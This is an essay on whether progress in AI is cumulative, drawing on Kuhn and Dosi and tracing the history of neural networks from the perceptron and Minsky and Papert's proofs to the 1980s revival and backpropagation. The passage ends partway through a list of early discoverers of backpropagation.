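# Whether progress in AI is cumulative, or its approaches can be abandoned and revived

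## What would it mean for progress in AI to be cumulative?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that tries to build machines that can do things for which people need intelligence, such as playing chess, diagnosing a disease or holding a conversation. Its researchers have never fully agreed on how to do this, and two broad approaches have competed for most of the field's history. In symbolic AI, people write knowledge down as explicit symbols and rules, and a program searches through them or applies them step by step. A medical program might have a rule that links a symptom to a possible cause, and use the rule when a patient shows the symptom. In connectionism, the machine is a neural network, which is made of many simple units with connections between them. Each connection has a number, called its weight, that determines how strongly one unit affects the next. An automatic procedure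 called training sets the weights by running through examples, measuring how far the network's output is from the right answer, and adjusting the weights to reduce the error. The result is a long list of numbers that anyone with the file can copy.

People often say that AI can only move forward because an idea, once discovered, cannot be unlearned. This cumulative claim matters because, if it were true without qualification, nobody could stop or reverse progress in AI.

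The history of neural networks looks like a counterexample to the claim that progress in AI is cumulative. Researchers largely dropped them around 1970, took them up again in the 1980s, lost interest a second time, and then built most of today's AI on them. Some kind of progress was reversed at least twice, but it is not obvious what kind, because the early papers on neural networks stayed in libraries throughout.

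### Paradigms, and what a new one leaves out

Much of the vocabulary for this kind of change comes from Thomas Kuhn, a physicist who became a historian and philosopher of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) described paradigms as the source of a mature scientific community's methods, problems and standards for solutions. He used the word loosely, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* separates a narrow use, a model piece of research that others imitate (such as Lavoisier's work with the chemical balance), from a wide one, the whole set of commitments that a community shares. The wide use is more helpful for AI, where a paradigm is the problems, methods and standards that a research community shares.

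While a paradigm holds, researchers solve puzzles within it. They expect the puzzles to have solutions and know roughly what a solution should look like, and the stock of solutions grows. Kuhn called this normal science and considered it cumulative. But some puzzles may go unsolved for so long that researchers lose confidence in the paradigm. If the community then adopts a rival, that is a revolution, which Kuhn defined as a non-cumulative episode in which a new paradigm replaces the old one in whole or in part.

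Philosophers call what is lost when one theory replaces another "Kuhn loss". After a revolution, scientists may no longer have an explanation for something their predecessors thought they had explained. Kuhn's example comes from chemistry. Chemists before Lavoisier held that bodies burn because they are rich in phlogiston. They also held that every metal is an elementary earth combined with phlogiston, and this shared ingredient explained why metals resemble one another much more than their ores do. Lavoisier's reform removed phlogiston, and that explanation with it. Instead of finding a new explanation, chemists changed their standards, and for much of the nineteenth century nobody faulted a chemical theory for failing to explain the qualities of compounds. In the twentieth century quantum mechanics made such questions respectable again, and chemists now explain the colour of a substance,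 or why it is a solid or a gas, with great success.

The question came back with a new answer, but phlogiston did not. The old answer remained readable throughout, and Kuhn could set it out in detail in 1962 because the books survive. Kuhn loss happens inside a community when its members stop asking a question or stop accepting an old answer to it, even though the written record remains.

Kuhn still believed that science progresses, which complicates citing him against the claim that progress is cumulative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that a new theory must keep nearly all of its predecessor's power to solve quantitative problems, and that the losses are in qualitative explanation. In a postscript to the book, he argued that an outsider could tell the later of two related theories from the earlier by features such as its accuracy and the number of problems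 it solves, and he called scientific development "a unidirectional and irreversible process".

Thomas Kuhn thought that science looks more cumulative than it is, and in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* he blamed the textbooks. Textbooks are rewritten after each revolution, and they keep only the past work that can be presented as a contribution to current problems. Scientists do the same to their own history. Newton credited Galileo with discovering that a constant force of gravity produces a motion proportional to the square of the time, though Galileo's discussion of falling bodies rarely mentions forces. Someone who learns AI from a current account of neural networks can get the same false impression of steady progress, because such accounts leave out the dead ends and the years of neglect.

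### Paradigms in engineering

Kuhn wrote about theories of nature, whereas AI researchers mostly build things. In *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, the economist Giovanni Dosi (1982) proposed that technologies have paradigms too. According to Dosi and Yu (2018), in *Capabilities Accumulation and Development*, a technological paradigm includes a body of practice and the artefacts it needs, a body of understanding, some of it private and much of it common to the profession, and quite often a notion of the design to aim for. Engineers inside a paradigm improve their products along a trajectory, a fairly constant direction over long periods.

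A new paradigm changes what counts as an improvement. Engineers working with vacuum tubes cared about heat loss, miniaturisation and reliability. With solid-state components, heat loss mattered relatively less and miniaturisation much more. In Dosi's view, technical progress comes from the interaction of technical and economic factors, so a design that could have worked may still lose out.

Dosi and Yu also ask why a lagging firm does not simply adopt the best technique in its industry. Their answer is that it does not know how. Even with all the blueprints, and all the machinery as well, the firm might do much worse than the leader, because part of technological knowledge is tacit and resides in the routines of an organisation. They compare this to cooking: they would bet that most eaters around the world would rank English cooks below French, Chinese, Italian or Indian ones working from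 identical recipes. (The bet illustrates the point and proves nothing, but they also cite wide and persistent differences between firms.)

### What can last and what can vanish

If blueprints, machines and skill can come apart in a factory, they can come apart in a research field. When someone says that an approach to AI survived, or died, the statement could be about any of the following:

- Published ideas: theorems, algorithms, papers, whatever is in writing and open to any reader. A single surviving copy is enough to preserve one.
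- Know-how, or tacit knowledge: the skill of people and teams that written instructions do not fully convey. It disappears when those people retire or move to other work and nobody has learned from them.
- Artefacts: the things a paradigm runs on, including code, datasets, trained weights, chips and data centres. Files cost almost nothing to copy. Chips and buildings wear out.
- Commitment: the people, money and institutions behind an approach. All of it can leave while the rest is still in good order.

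The ideas of phlogiston chemistry are still in print, but nobody is committed to them today. Dosi and Yu's lagging firm has the ideas and the artefacts but lacks the know-how. Similarly, someone who copies the weights of a trained network has a working artefact but may not know how to train another network. Worries about losing nuclear weapons know-how are similar, since a design document can outlast everyone who could build a weapon from it.

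When an approach falls from favour, it helps to distinguish abandonment, loss and refutation. Abandonment means that people stop being committed to the approach, whether or not anyone forgets anything. Loss means that knowledge or skill disappears, so somebody has to work it out again. Most Kuhn loss is therefore abandonment, despite the name. Refutation means that somebody shows a claim is false.

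Kuhn argued that scientists can abandon an approach without first refuting it. No theory fits all the facts, he observed, so if every misfit were a ground for rejection, scientists ought to reject all theories at all times. Instead, they compare a paradigm with a rival, and they look for a rival only after persistent failure. Patton's *Kuhn-Loss, Persuasion, and Incommensurability Again* distinguishes a failed test from a crisis. When a theory fails a test, its prediction was wrong, but the paradigm around it may be sound. A paradigm is in crisis when the people working in it no longer know what to make of what they observe. On this reading, evidence alone does not settle the choice of a new paradigm, because the two sides disagree about which problems matter, so persuasion is also needed.

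As Kuhn's account implies, a research community can abandon an approach that nobody has refuted, or keep one whose failures everybody knows. Popular retellings of the dispute over the perceptron, an early neural network, tend to miss this. One can accept the point and still think that Kuhn underrated falsification, which Karl Popper, his main opponent on this question, put at the centre of science.

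Reviving an abandoned approach takes people and money. If the earlier work has been lost, those people must also redo it. No amount of money can make a refuted claim true, but a refutation applies only to the claim it addresses. For example, a proof that one kind of network cannot do a task does not show that a different kind cannot do it.

### Two versions of the cumulative claim

"Progress in AI does not go backwards" can mean that published ideas stay available, or that what people can build never declines. These are separate claims, but arguments that progress is cumulative usually start from the first and conclude the second.

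The version about ideas is close to true. The best objection is that people can have access to a text without being able to understand it. When Kuhn first read Aristotle's scientific work, he was bewildered, and he understood it only once he stopped reading it through later physics. A word's meaning can also change while its definition stays much the same. Robert Boyle's seventeenth-century definition of a chemical element is quite close to the modern one, but he offered it to argue that no such things exist. But as Patton recounts, Kuhn later narrowed his thesis, so that only a handful of terms fail to carry over from one paradigm to the next, and critics have pointed out how much practice continues unchanged. The objection is probably even weaker for AI, because a reader who is unsure whether she has understood an old algorithm can program it and see what it does.

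The version about capability needs much more. Write *I* for the stock of published ideas, *K* for know-how, *A* for artefacts and *R* for commitment. What people can build at a given time, *C*, depends on all four:

*C* = *f*(*I*, *K*, *A*, *R*)

Suppose, generously, that more of any of these never does harm. If published ideas stay available, *I* never shrinks. It does not follow that *C* never shrinks, because *K*, *A* or *R* can fall while *I* stands still or even grows. The lagging firm shows how large the effect of *K* alone might be: hold the blueprints and the machinery fixed, vary the skill, and output varies with it. (Nor does a fall in one term guarantee a fall in *C*. Better chips may make up for a thinner supply of experts.)

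A defender of the stronger version can add the premise that whoever has the ideas can rebuild everything else, so any decline is temporary. That may well be right, but a temporary decline can last a few months or several generations. Chemists had no accepted explanation of why metals resemble one another for much of the nineteenth century. The permanence of ideas guarantees that whoever starts again does not start from nothing, but how long the rebuilding takes and what it costs depend on how much know-how, equipment and commitment are left.

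### How far Kuhn's scheme fits AI

In *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, Dhar (2023) applied Kuhn's idea of paradigms to AI and counted four. The first, which he dates from the 1960s to the late 1980s, was expert systems, programs that hold a specialist's knowledge as rules. Each paradigm ran into a bottleneck that the next one eased.

| Paradigm | Model solution | Source of knowledge | Bottleneck |
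|---|---|---|---|
| Expert systems | Rules | Human experts | Getting reliable rules out of experts, and maintaining them |
| Machine learning | Rules or networks that a program derives from data | Adds databases | People had to turn raw data into usable features |
| Deep learning | Neural networks with many layers | Adds images, sound and other sensory input | Developers tuned each system to a single task |
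| General intelligence | Large networks with broad prior training, such as those behind ChatGPT | Adds nearly everything | Trust |

Parts of this account fit Kuhn's well. The bottlenecks correspond to his stubborn puzzles, and Dhar also describes something very like a Kuhn loss. An expert system stores each relationship in a self-contained piece that a person can read, whereas a neural network spreads it over the weights. Dhar wrote in 2023 that researchers did not understand how such networks organise what they have learned. The field gained predictive power but lost explanation, the kind of loss Kuhn expected. The loss was perhaps smaller than it sounds, because readable rules did not add up to a predictable system. In the magazine version of *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, Dhar notes that rules which made sense in isolation often worked badly when combined with many others.

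Other parts of Dhar's account fit Kuhn's badly. Dhar's four stages run in one direction, and each adds a source of knowledge to those before it. This is a cumulative history told in Kuhn's vocabulary, and it has no place for an approach that is abandoned and later revived. Neural networks appear under machine learning and become dominant under deep learning, and a reader would not learn that researchers had once given up on them. Dhar was explaining bottlenecks and did not need that episode, but omitting it makes progress look cumulative, as Kuhn complained that textbooks do.

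Kuhn's account is also hard to apply to AI because he held that a mature science has one paradigm at a time, while AI has several approaches in use at once. Michaelson (2020) raised the same problem against computer scientists who speak of several coexisting "programming paradigms", and suggested that these are better seen as traditions within a single paradigm. Dhar allows that an old paradigm in AI may survive beside a new one. He leaves out the early work on game-playing search, which is still an active line of research and has since produced championship-level programs such as AlphaGo, for the board game Go. Kuhn did describe fields with several competing schools, but he considered them immature and unlikely to make collective progress, which is hard to reconcile with what AI has achieved.

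The simpler explanation is that AI is largely engineering. Chemists had to choose between contradictory theories of combustion because both could not be right, but a diagnostic program made of rules and one made of trained weights can both work, and a hospital can run either or both. Dosi's version of the paradigm fits this better. Dosi and Yu say that clear-cut revolutions do not always occur, and they cite the convergence of industrial automation with AI as a current example of old and new knowledge intertwining. Their version also counts artefacts as part of the paradigm. According to Dhar, advances in parallel-processing hardware were critical to making deep networks feasible at scale. Engineers may therefore be right to set an approach aside when they lack suitable machines, and their successors may be right to revive it once those machines exist, even if the published idea has hardly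 changed.

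## Why were neural networks dropped around 1970, and what survived?

Around 1970, researchers gave up on the perceptron, the neural network that Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, had devised in the late 1950s with money from the US Navy. The Navy showed it to the press in 1958 as a program running on an IBM 704 computer. Rosenblatt thought the perceptron would come closer to the human brain than any other technology. Newspapers reported that such machines would soon see, beat people at chess and reproduce.

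The popular story that a feud ended neural network research is partly true, but its mathematics and dates are wrong. In this story, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proved in their 1969 book *Perceptrons* that a perceptron cannot compute a very simple function, and discouraged researchers abandoned the field. IISc Connect's *The Perceptron* (2026) still gives scientific rivalry as a key reason why AI took nearly half a century to show its power.

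### How a perceptron learns

A perceptron sorts inputs into two classes. Rosenblatt's machine had a grid of light sensors, which he called a retina, a middle layer of units, and an output unit. He chose the connections from the retina to the middle layer largely at random, and training changed only the weights leading into the output unit.

The simplest case has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, connected straight to the output unit. Each input is 0 or 1. The unit multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold *t*:

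*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ ≥ *t*

A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold. Otherwise it outputs 0. To train it, someone shows it examples with known answers. If it answers correctly, nothing changes. If it outputs 0 when it should output 1, the learning rule adds each input to its weight and lowers the threshold by one. If it outputs 1 when it should output 0, the rule subtracts each input from its weight and raises the threshold by one.

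The unit can learn OR, for example, where the answer is 1 if at least one input is 1. Both weights and the threshold start at zero. The input (0, 0) gives a total of 0, which reaches the threshold, so the unit wrongly outputs 1 and the threshold rises to 1. The input (1, 0) now gives a total of 0, which is below the threshold, so the unit wrongly outputs 0. *w*₁ then rises to 1 and the threshold falls back to 0. Repeating the four possible inputs in the same order leads to three more corrections, after which *w*₁ = 1, *w*₂ = 1 and *t* = 1, and the unit gives the right answer for all four inputs.

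Rosenblatt and his colleagues proved that if some setting of the weights and threshold solves a task, the learning rule finds a solution after a finite number of corrections. But some tasks have no such setting.

### Exclusive-or

Exclusive-or, or XOR, is the standard example. The answer is 1 if exactly one of the two inputs is 1. A single unit would have to satisfy four inequalities, one for each possible input:

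- (0, 0) must give 0, so 0 < *t*
- (1, 0) must give 1, so *w*₁ ≥ *t*
- (0, 1) must give 1, so *w*₂ ≥ *t*
- (1, 1) must give 0, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ < *t*

Adding the second and third inequalities gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≥ 2*t*. Because *t* is positive, *w*₁ + *w*₂ must be larger than *t*, but the fourth inequality requires it to be smaller. No choice of weights can satisfy both, so the learning rule would keep making corrections forever.

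Two extra units between the inputs and the output, called hidden units, solve the problem. Both add up the two inputs with weights of 1. The first has a threshold of 1, so it computes OR, and the second has a threshold of 2, so it computes AND (both inputs are 1). The output unit gives OR a weight of 1 and AND a weight of −1, and has a threshold of 1.

| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | OR | AND | OR − AND | Output |
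|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All of this was known before 1969. A single unit can compute NAND (the opposite of AND), and engineers can build any logic circuit out of NAND gates, so networks of these units can compute any logical function. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who introduced the mathematical neuron in the 1940s, already knew how powerful such networks were.

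A person worked out the weights in the table by hand, and the difficulty was in training a network to find them. Rosenblatt's rule requires the correct output for each unit it trains, but the examples give it only for the output unit. If the network gets (1, 1) wrong, the fault may lie in the OR unit, the AND unit or the output unit, and the rule provides no way to tell which.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

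Naskrecki notes in *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a chapter of a university course, that Minsky had built one of the first neural network machines in 1951. Minsky and Papert asked what perceptrons could do as the retina (the input grid) grew. Their perceptrons had a middle layer of fixed units, each connected to some of the points on the retina, and one output unit that learned.

The key concept in the book is order. Yuxi Liu, who has written a guide to its mathematics, defines the order of a unit as the number of points it connects to with nonzero weight. The order of a machine is the highest order among its middle units, and the order of a task is the lowest order a machine needs to perform it. XOR has order 2. A middle unit connected to both inputs can compute their product, and the expression *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*x*₁*x*₂ equals 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. So the perceptrons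 in the book can compute XOR. Minsky and Papert wanted to know which tasks stay low in order however large the retina gets, because only those tasks suit a machine made of many simple units that each take input from a small part of the picture.

Parity extends XOR to any number of inputs. The machine must determine whether the number of active points is odd. Minsky and Papert proved that the order of parity equals the number of points on the retina, so at least one middle unit needs a connection to every point, which defeats the purpose of having simple local parts.

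The proof relies on the fact that parity depends only on how many points are active. If a machine computes parity, averaging it over every rearrangement of the retina gives another machine that does too. In the averaged machine, the total that reaches the output unit depends only on the number of active points. If the machine has order *k*, this total is a polynomial of degree at most *k* in that number. The total must be below the threshold for 0 active points, at or above it for 1, below it for 2, and so on, so on a retina with *N* points it must cross the threshold *N* times. A polynomial needs a degree of at least *N* to do that, so *k* must be at least *N*.

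The weights are also a problem. To separate odd from even by a clear margin, the averaged machine needs a largest weight of at least 2^(*N* − 1), where *N* is the number of points on the retina. With only twenty points, that is more than half a million. Minsky and Papert argued that a machine has hardly formed an abstraction if its weights take more memory than a list of all the figures.

Their other famous result is about connectedness, the problem of deciding whether a figure is all in one piece. They proved that its order grows with the retina, at least as fast as the cube root of the number of points. For example, in a rectangle with 101 rows of 10,000 points, filling in every other row, starting with the first, leaves 50 empty rows. The figure is in one piece only if each of those 50 rows contains at least one active point to join the filled rows above and below it. Minsky and Papert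 had already shown that checking 50 rows of that length requires a unit with at least 50 connections.

The theorem matters because no fixed number of connections is enough for every retina. Fifty connections on a retina of a million points would not have stopped an engineer on its own. Minsky and Papert also showed that a small serial program can solve the same problem by moving around the picture one step at a time and remembering just two locations, which made the ordinary digital computer look like the better tool.

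*Perceptrons* also contained positive findings. For example, a perceptron of order 4 can work out the number of separate pieces in a figure minus the number of holes. Papert protested in 1988 that more than half of the book was in favour of perceptrons.

### What they only guessed

These theorems apply to perceptrons in which only the output unit learns. Minsky and Papert had no theorem about networks with several layers of learning units, which almost all neural networks have today. They wrote of "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", but also said that somebody should find out whether the judgement was right, and that a powerful theorem about learning in such networks might yet be found. In a 1971 report for funding agencies, they said that almost nothing was known about networks with a hidden layer of perceptrons, but that they believed these could do little more than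 a perceptron of low order.

Rosenblatt's colleague David Block objected in a 1970 review of Minsky and Papert's book that no perceptron enthusiast would consider the simple perceptron typical. Researchers had studied it first because they could prove things about it, and they meant to move on to machines with more layers and with feedback. Bernard Widrow, who ran a neural network group at Stanford, later called the things the book had proved impossible "pretty much irrelevant", because his group was already working with more complicated networks.

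Nobody refuted neural networks in 1969, and Papert himself made fun of the idea that he had. In *One AI or Many?* (Daily Papert), he retells the episode as a version of Snow White, with neural networks as the princess. He and Minsky show the world a heart as proof of her death, but it is a pig's heart.

Still, Block's reply asked people to be patient with an approach that had no good method for training more than one layer, and he admitted that the work on four-layer perceptrons had been difficult. Backpropagation later solved this problem with mathematics that was available in the 1960s, and it is unclear why nobody in Rosenblatt's generation applied it. Liu's *backstory of backpropagation* lists some guesses, with bad luck first. Another is that researchers modelled their units on neurons that either fire or do not. The output of such a unit jumps from 0 to 1, so a small change to a weight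 usually has no effect, and a training method has no gradual improvement to follow. Researchers may also have feared that a method of small improvements would get stuck at a mediocre solution.

### Did the book kill the field?

The best evidence comes from the sociologist Mikel Olazaran, who interviewed many of the participants in 1989. In *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), he argued that the popular story, in which Minsky and Papert disposed of neural networks, confuses cause and effect. People came to believe it because the field had already lost its funding and most of its researchers, and nobody with any influence remained to dispute it.

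The dates support him. Neural network research was in serious trouble by 1965 or 1966, and many of the arguments in the book were already well known by then. A 1981 profile of Minsky, which Olazaran quotes, also dates his and Papert's decision to "kill the perceptron" to the mid-1960s. In the same profile Minsky gave the book the credit, saying that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons and that "our book put a stop to those". That is a boast made twelve years later, and it does not fit what the main research groups were doing in the 1960s. (When neural networks were popular again in 1988, he and Papert blamed the technical problems of perceptrons for the decline, and not their book.)

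According to Olazaran, symbolic AI had stronger backing than neural networks. The large sums for AI research came from the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which had chosen symbolic AI. The centres it funded, at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, also had most of the access to computers. Digital computers were improving quickly and suited symbolic programs, which run one step at a time. Early neural network machines stored their weights in analogue hardware, and analogue computing was going out of use. Once symbolic AI had the students, laboratories and machines, its success looked like proof that no alternative existed. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of its founders, cited the lack of a competing hypothesis as evidence for the symbolic approach.

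Hostility played some part too. Stephen Grossberg, who was developing his own theory of neural networks as a professor at MIT from 1967 to 1975, recalled both indifference to his work and "political hostility" from Minsky and Papert. He was not a neutral witness, but the two sides were competing for the same money, and Minsky and Papert said openly that they had wanted to stop funding from being wasted on perceptrons.

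Olazaran goes further and says that Minsky and Papert's criticism was not intrinsically more rational than the defence. This seems right about Minsky and Papert's guess on multilayer networks, where neither side had a proof. It is less convincing as an account of the whole decline. Both sides knew that nobody could train several layers well, and some researchers left because their machines did not work well enough. In Liu's view, early connectionism died because of technical limits to scaling. The social and technical explanations are compatible, since funders wanted results and a group that could not train its larger networks had few to offer.

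### Three ways out

According to Olazaran's *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy* (1993), the three main American groups left neural network research at different times and for different reasons.

Widrow's group took its learning rule somewhere else. The group had built a unit called the adaline, which is like a perceptron except that its rule, known as least mean squares (LMS), looks at the total before the threshold turns it into a 0 or a 1. The rule measures how far the total is from the desired value and changes each weight in proportion to the error and to the input:

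change in *w*ᵢ = *α* × (desired total − actual total) × *x*ᵢ

Here *α* is a small number that sets the speed of learning. Because the rule works on continuous quantities, it also suits signals such as the sound on a telephone line. After trouble with their neural network machines in the mid-1960s, Widrow and his colleagues turned to adaptive filters, which adjust themselves to the signal they receive, and used them in antennas and telephone systems. The filters worked well, and by 1969 the group saw no practical reason to return to a contested field and respond to a book.

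The group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) stopped working on neural networks because its funding ended in 1966. Rosenblatt had persuaded its researchers to work on perceptrons, and they had built a series of machines called Minos. Without funding, most of them thought it would be impractical to continue. They moved into robotics and built Shakey, a mobile robot that became a leading project of symbolic AI. By the time *Perceptrons* appeared, their views were closer to Minsky's than to Rosenblatt's.

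Rosenblatt never gave up on neural networks. In the late 1960s he was building a perceptron called Tobermory, which filled a large room. He wanted it to see, hear and speak, so that it could notice a mouse running across the room and say what it was. But he could not get the money for a large project. His main supporter, the Office of Naval Research (ONR), typically gave grants of $40,000 to $50,000, whereas ARPA could spend millions. Marvin Denicoff, an ONR official, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums well before Minsky and Papert's book came out, because he was offering science rather than a practical application.

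Richard O'Brien, a colleague at Cornell, remembered it differently. He said that Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year in grants until the Mansfield amendment, a provision in the Pentagon's budget for 1970 that limited military funding to research with direct military relevance. The amendment may well have hurt Rosenblatt in his last years, but it came too late to explain why the other two groups had left.

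The officials who knew the work doubted that a bigger grant would have brought modern AI forward by decades. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at ONR, thought a large machine would have been pointless with the electronics of the time. Denicoff said that every field has people who claim they needed just one more year and one more million dollars. Both men had an interest in defending their decisions. Rosenblatt, the perceptron's only prominent advocate, died in a boating accident in July 1971, on his forty-third birthday.

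### AI grew while neural networks shrank

In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh disputes the popular account of 1974 to 1980 as the first "AI winter", when funding and interest collapsed. If that account, which is often repeated, were right, neural networks might just have been one victim of a general slump. Haigh's main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the professional body for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, by which time one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also grew steadily more common in books during the 1970s.

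Society membership is a rough measure because it counts anyone interested enough to pay a subscription, and Haigh calls it a first step. He accepts that a few famous laboratories may have suffered when ARPA began to demand direct military uses, and he thinks their graduates have shaped how people in the field remember the decade. But the membership figures are hard to reconcile with a general collapse.

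SIGART did not count its members by approach, so its membership figures are only indirect evidence about neural networks, but they are still quite useful. If AI was growing throughout the 1970s, the decline of neural networks was not part of a wider retreat from AI. Researchers and funders chose a different way of doing AI, and many more people then joined them. Haigh's figures on word use offer some support for this. Mentions of cybernetics and automata, the older fields in which neural networks had been prominent, fell sharply while mentions of artificial intelligence rose.

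The mathematician James Lighthill, whose 1973 report for a British research council is usually blamed for the supposed winter, was more favourable to brain modelling than to ambitious AI. According to Communications of the ACM, he endorsed both computer work on how the brain functions and practical automation, but opposed the attempt to join the two in a general science of machine intelligence.

### Who carried on

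Neural network research continued through the 1970s on a small scale, mostly outside AI. According to Olazaran, it moved into neuroscience and psychology, and Europe and Japan had a larger share of it than before. The researchers who stayed were often more interested in how brains organise themselves than in building a useful machine, so the failure of perceptrons as a technology mattered less to them.

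Much of their work was on networks that learn without a teacher. Rosenblatt's rule needs someone to supply the right answers, which a brain rarely gets. In Germany, Christoph von der Malsburg showed in 1973 how a network could organise itself in response to its inputs. He and David Willshaw then modelled how neighbouring nerve cells on one sheet might become connected to neighbouring cells on another, as happens between the eye and the brain. In Finland, Teuvo Kohonen turned this idea into a general algorithm in 1982, which arranges data on a map so that similar items end up close together. Grossberg published his own theory of learning without a teacher in 1976.

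Kohonen, Willshaw and the American psychologist James Anderson built networks that worked as associative memories. These find an item by its content, rather than by its address as a computer normally does, so part of a pattern is enough to recover the rest. In Japan, Shun-ichi Amari developed the mathematics of self-organising networks, and Kunihiko Fukushima built layered networks for recognising visual patterns. One of these, the neocognitron of 1980, could recognise a character even when its position changed.

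This work was important, but it did not become a movement. The researchers worked largely as individuals, far from the main centres of AI, and Olazaran thinks they were too isolated to reopen the argument.

Neural networks therefore lost money, students and laboratories to symbolic AI around 1970, above all in the United States, and most of the withdrawal had happened before Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons*. The published ideas all survived. *Perceptrons* helped to preserve one of them, because its remark about sterile extensions showed readers exactly which problem was still open. Olazaran says that learning in multilayer networks became a clearer challenge to neural network researchers after 1969.

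Know-how survived unevenly. Widrow's engineers kept using and improving a learning rule from neural network research throughout the 1970s, under another name and for other purposes, and the small groups in neuroscience and psychology trained a few successors. The skill of building large perceptrons in hardware probably disappeared. Olazaran found that information about Rosenblatt's last projects was "deeply buried", and he based his description of Tobermory on a colleague's memory. The early machines also went out of use. These were the nearest things to real losses in the episode, but they seem to have hindered later researchers very little, because networks could be simulated on digital computers, which improved every year whether or not anyone was using them for neural networks.

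## What brought neural networks back?

Neural networks came back twice, first in the 1980s and then, after a second period of neglect, around 2012. In the 1980s researchers found a practical way to train networks with hidden units. They had known that method for decades by 2012, but had lacked mostly labelled examples and computing power.

### Physicists and psychologists

The revival of the 1980s began largely outside AI. *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), a history of the rivalry between connectionism and symbolic AI, traces it to a meeting that Geoffrey Hinton, an English psychologist, and James Anderson organised in La Jolla, California, in June 1979. The meeting led to a research group of biologists, physicists and computer scientists, which published two volumes called *Parallel Distributed Processing* (PDP) in 1986. The group chose the name because "connectionism"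 had a bad reputation.

The PDP researchers wanted an alternative to the symbolic view of thinking. In their networks, all the units influence one another at the same time, and no central program controls them. The network settles into an answer that satisfies as many weak constraints as possible, rather than calculating one in stages.

John Hopfield, a physicist, had shown in 1982 how a network can settle. In a Hopfield network, every unit *i* has a state *s*ᵢ, which is +1 or −1, and the connection between two units has the same weight in both directions. One unit at a time adds up the states of the others, each multiplied by its weight, and switches to +1 if the total is positive or −1 if it is negative. Hopfield assigned each state of the network an energy:

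*E* = −½ Σ *w*ᵢⱼ *s*ᵢ *s*ⱼ

The part of *E* that involves unit *i* is −*s*ᵢ times the total the unit receives. Each update gives the unit the same sign as its total, which makes this part as low as possible, so no update raises the energy. The network has a finite number of states, so it eventually stops changing.

Storing a pattern means raising the weight between units that agree in it and lowering the weight between units that disagree. If the number of patterns is small enough, each ends up at or near a low point of the energy, and a network that starts from a damaged pattern usually settles into the complete one. Anderson and others had already built similar associative memories in the 1970s. Hopfield's version appealed to physicists because they used the same kind of energy formula for magnetic materials.

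A Hopfield network has no hidden units, so it did not solve the problem that had stopped Rosenblatt's generation. Hinton and the physicist Terry Sejnowski added hidden units in what they called a Boltzmann machine. They could train it, but only slowly, and backpropagation was much faster.

### How backpropagation works

When a network with hidden units gives a wrong answer, backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the error. The network needs units that respond gradually instead of jumping from 0 to 1. A common choice is a smooth curve, which turns a unit's total *z* into an output between 0 and 1:

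*σ*(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*))

The slope of this curve is easy to calculate. At any point it equals the unit's output times one minus the output.

Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden units and one output unit. The first hidden unit has weights of 1 and 1, and the second has weights of 1 and −1. The output unit gives the first hidden unit a weight of 1 and the second a weight of −1. (Thresholds are left out here, but they can be trained in the same way.) Both inputs are 1 and the right answer is 0, as in exclusive-or. One round of training then goes as follows:

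1. Run the network forwards. The hidden units have totals of 2 and 0, so their outputs are 0.881 and 0.5. The output unit's total is 0.881 − 0.5 = 0.381, and its output is 0.594.
2. Measure the error. A standard measure is half the square of the difference between the output and the right answer, which is 0.176 here.
3. Calculate how the error changes with the output unit's total. This is the difference times the slope of the curve: 0.594 × 0.594 × 0.406 = 0.143. Multiplying it by each hidden unit's output gives the effect of the two weights into the output unit, 0.126 and 0.072.
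4. Pass the 0.143 back to the hidden units. For each one, multiply it by the weight that connects the unit to the output and by the slope of the unit's own curve. This gives 0.143 × 1 × 0.105 = 0.015 for the first hidden unit and 0.143 × (−1) × 0.25 = −0.036 for the second.
5. Multiply each hidden unit's number by its inputs to get the effect of the four remaining weights. Both inputs are 1, so the effects are 0.015 twice and −0.036 twice.
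6. Lower each weight in proportion to its effect, which raises the weights whose effect is negative. If the step size is 1, the network's output for the same inputs falls from 0.594 to 0.553.

Training repeats this many times for every example. With more layers, step 4 repeats for each layer, which is why the method is called backpropagation.

Backpropagation's great advantage is speed. It calculates the effect of every weight in one backward sweep, which takes roughly as much work as running the network forwards. One could also measure each effect by changing the weight slightly and running the network again, but a network with 60 million weights would need 60 million extra runs for a single correction.

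Backpropagation also has two weaknesses that mattered later. First, it only moves downhill, so it may stop at a point that is lower than its surroundings but not the lowest, whereas Rosenblatt's rule always finds a solution if one exists. Second, the correction can shrink as it passes back through the layers. The slope in step 4 is never more than a quarter, so ten layers can reduce the correction to less than a millionth of its size unless large weights make up for it.

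### Why several people discovered it

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, made the method famous, but they were not the first to find it. Cardon and colleagues mention three earlier versions:

- Seppo Linnainmaa described the method in 1970. His journal article of 1976 has the title *Taylor expansion of the accumulated rounding error*.
- Paul Werbos described it in his 1974 thesis, *Beyond regression*, which was about prediction in the behavioural sciences.
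- Yann LeCun published a version in French in 1985.

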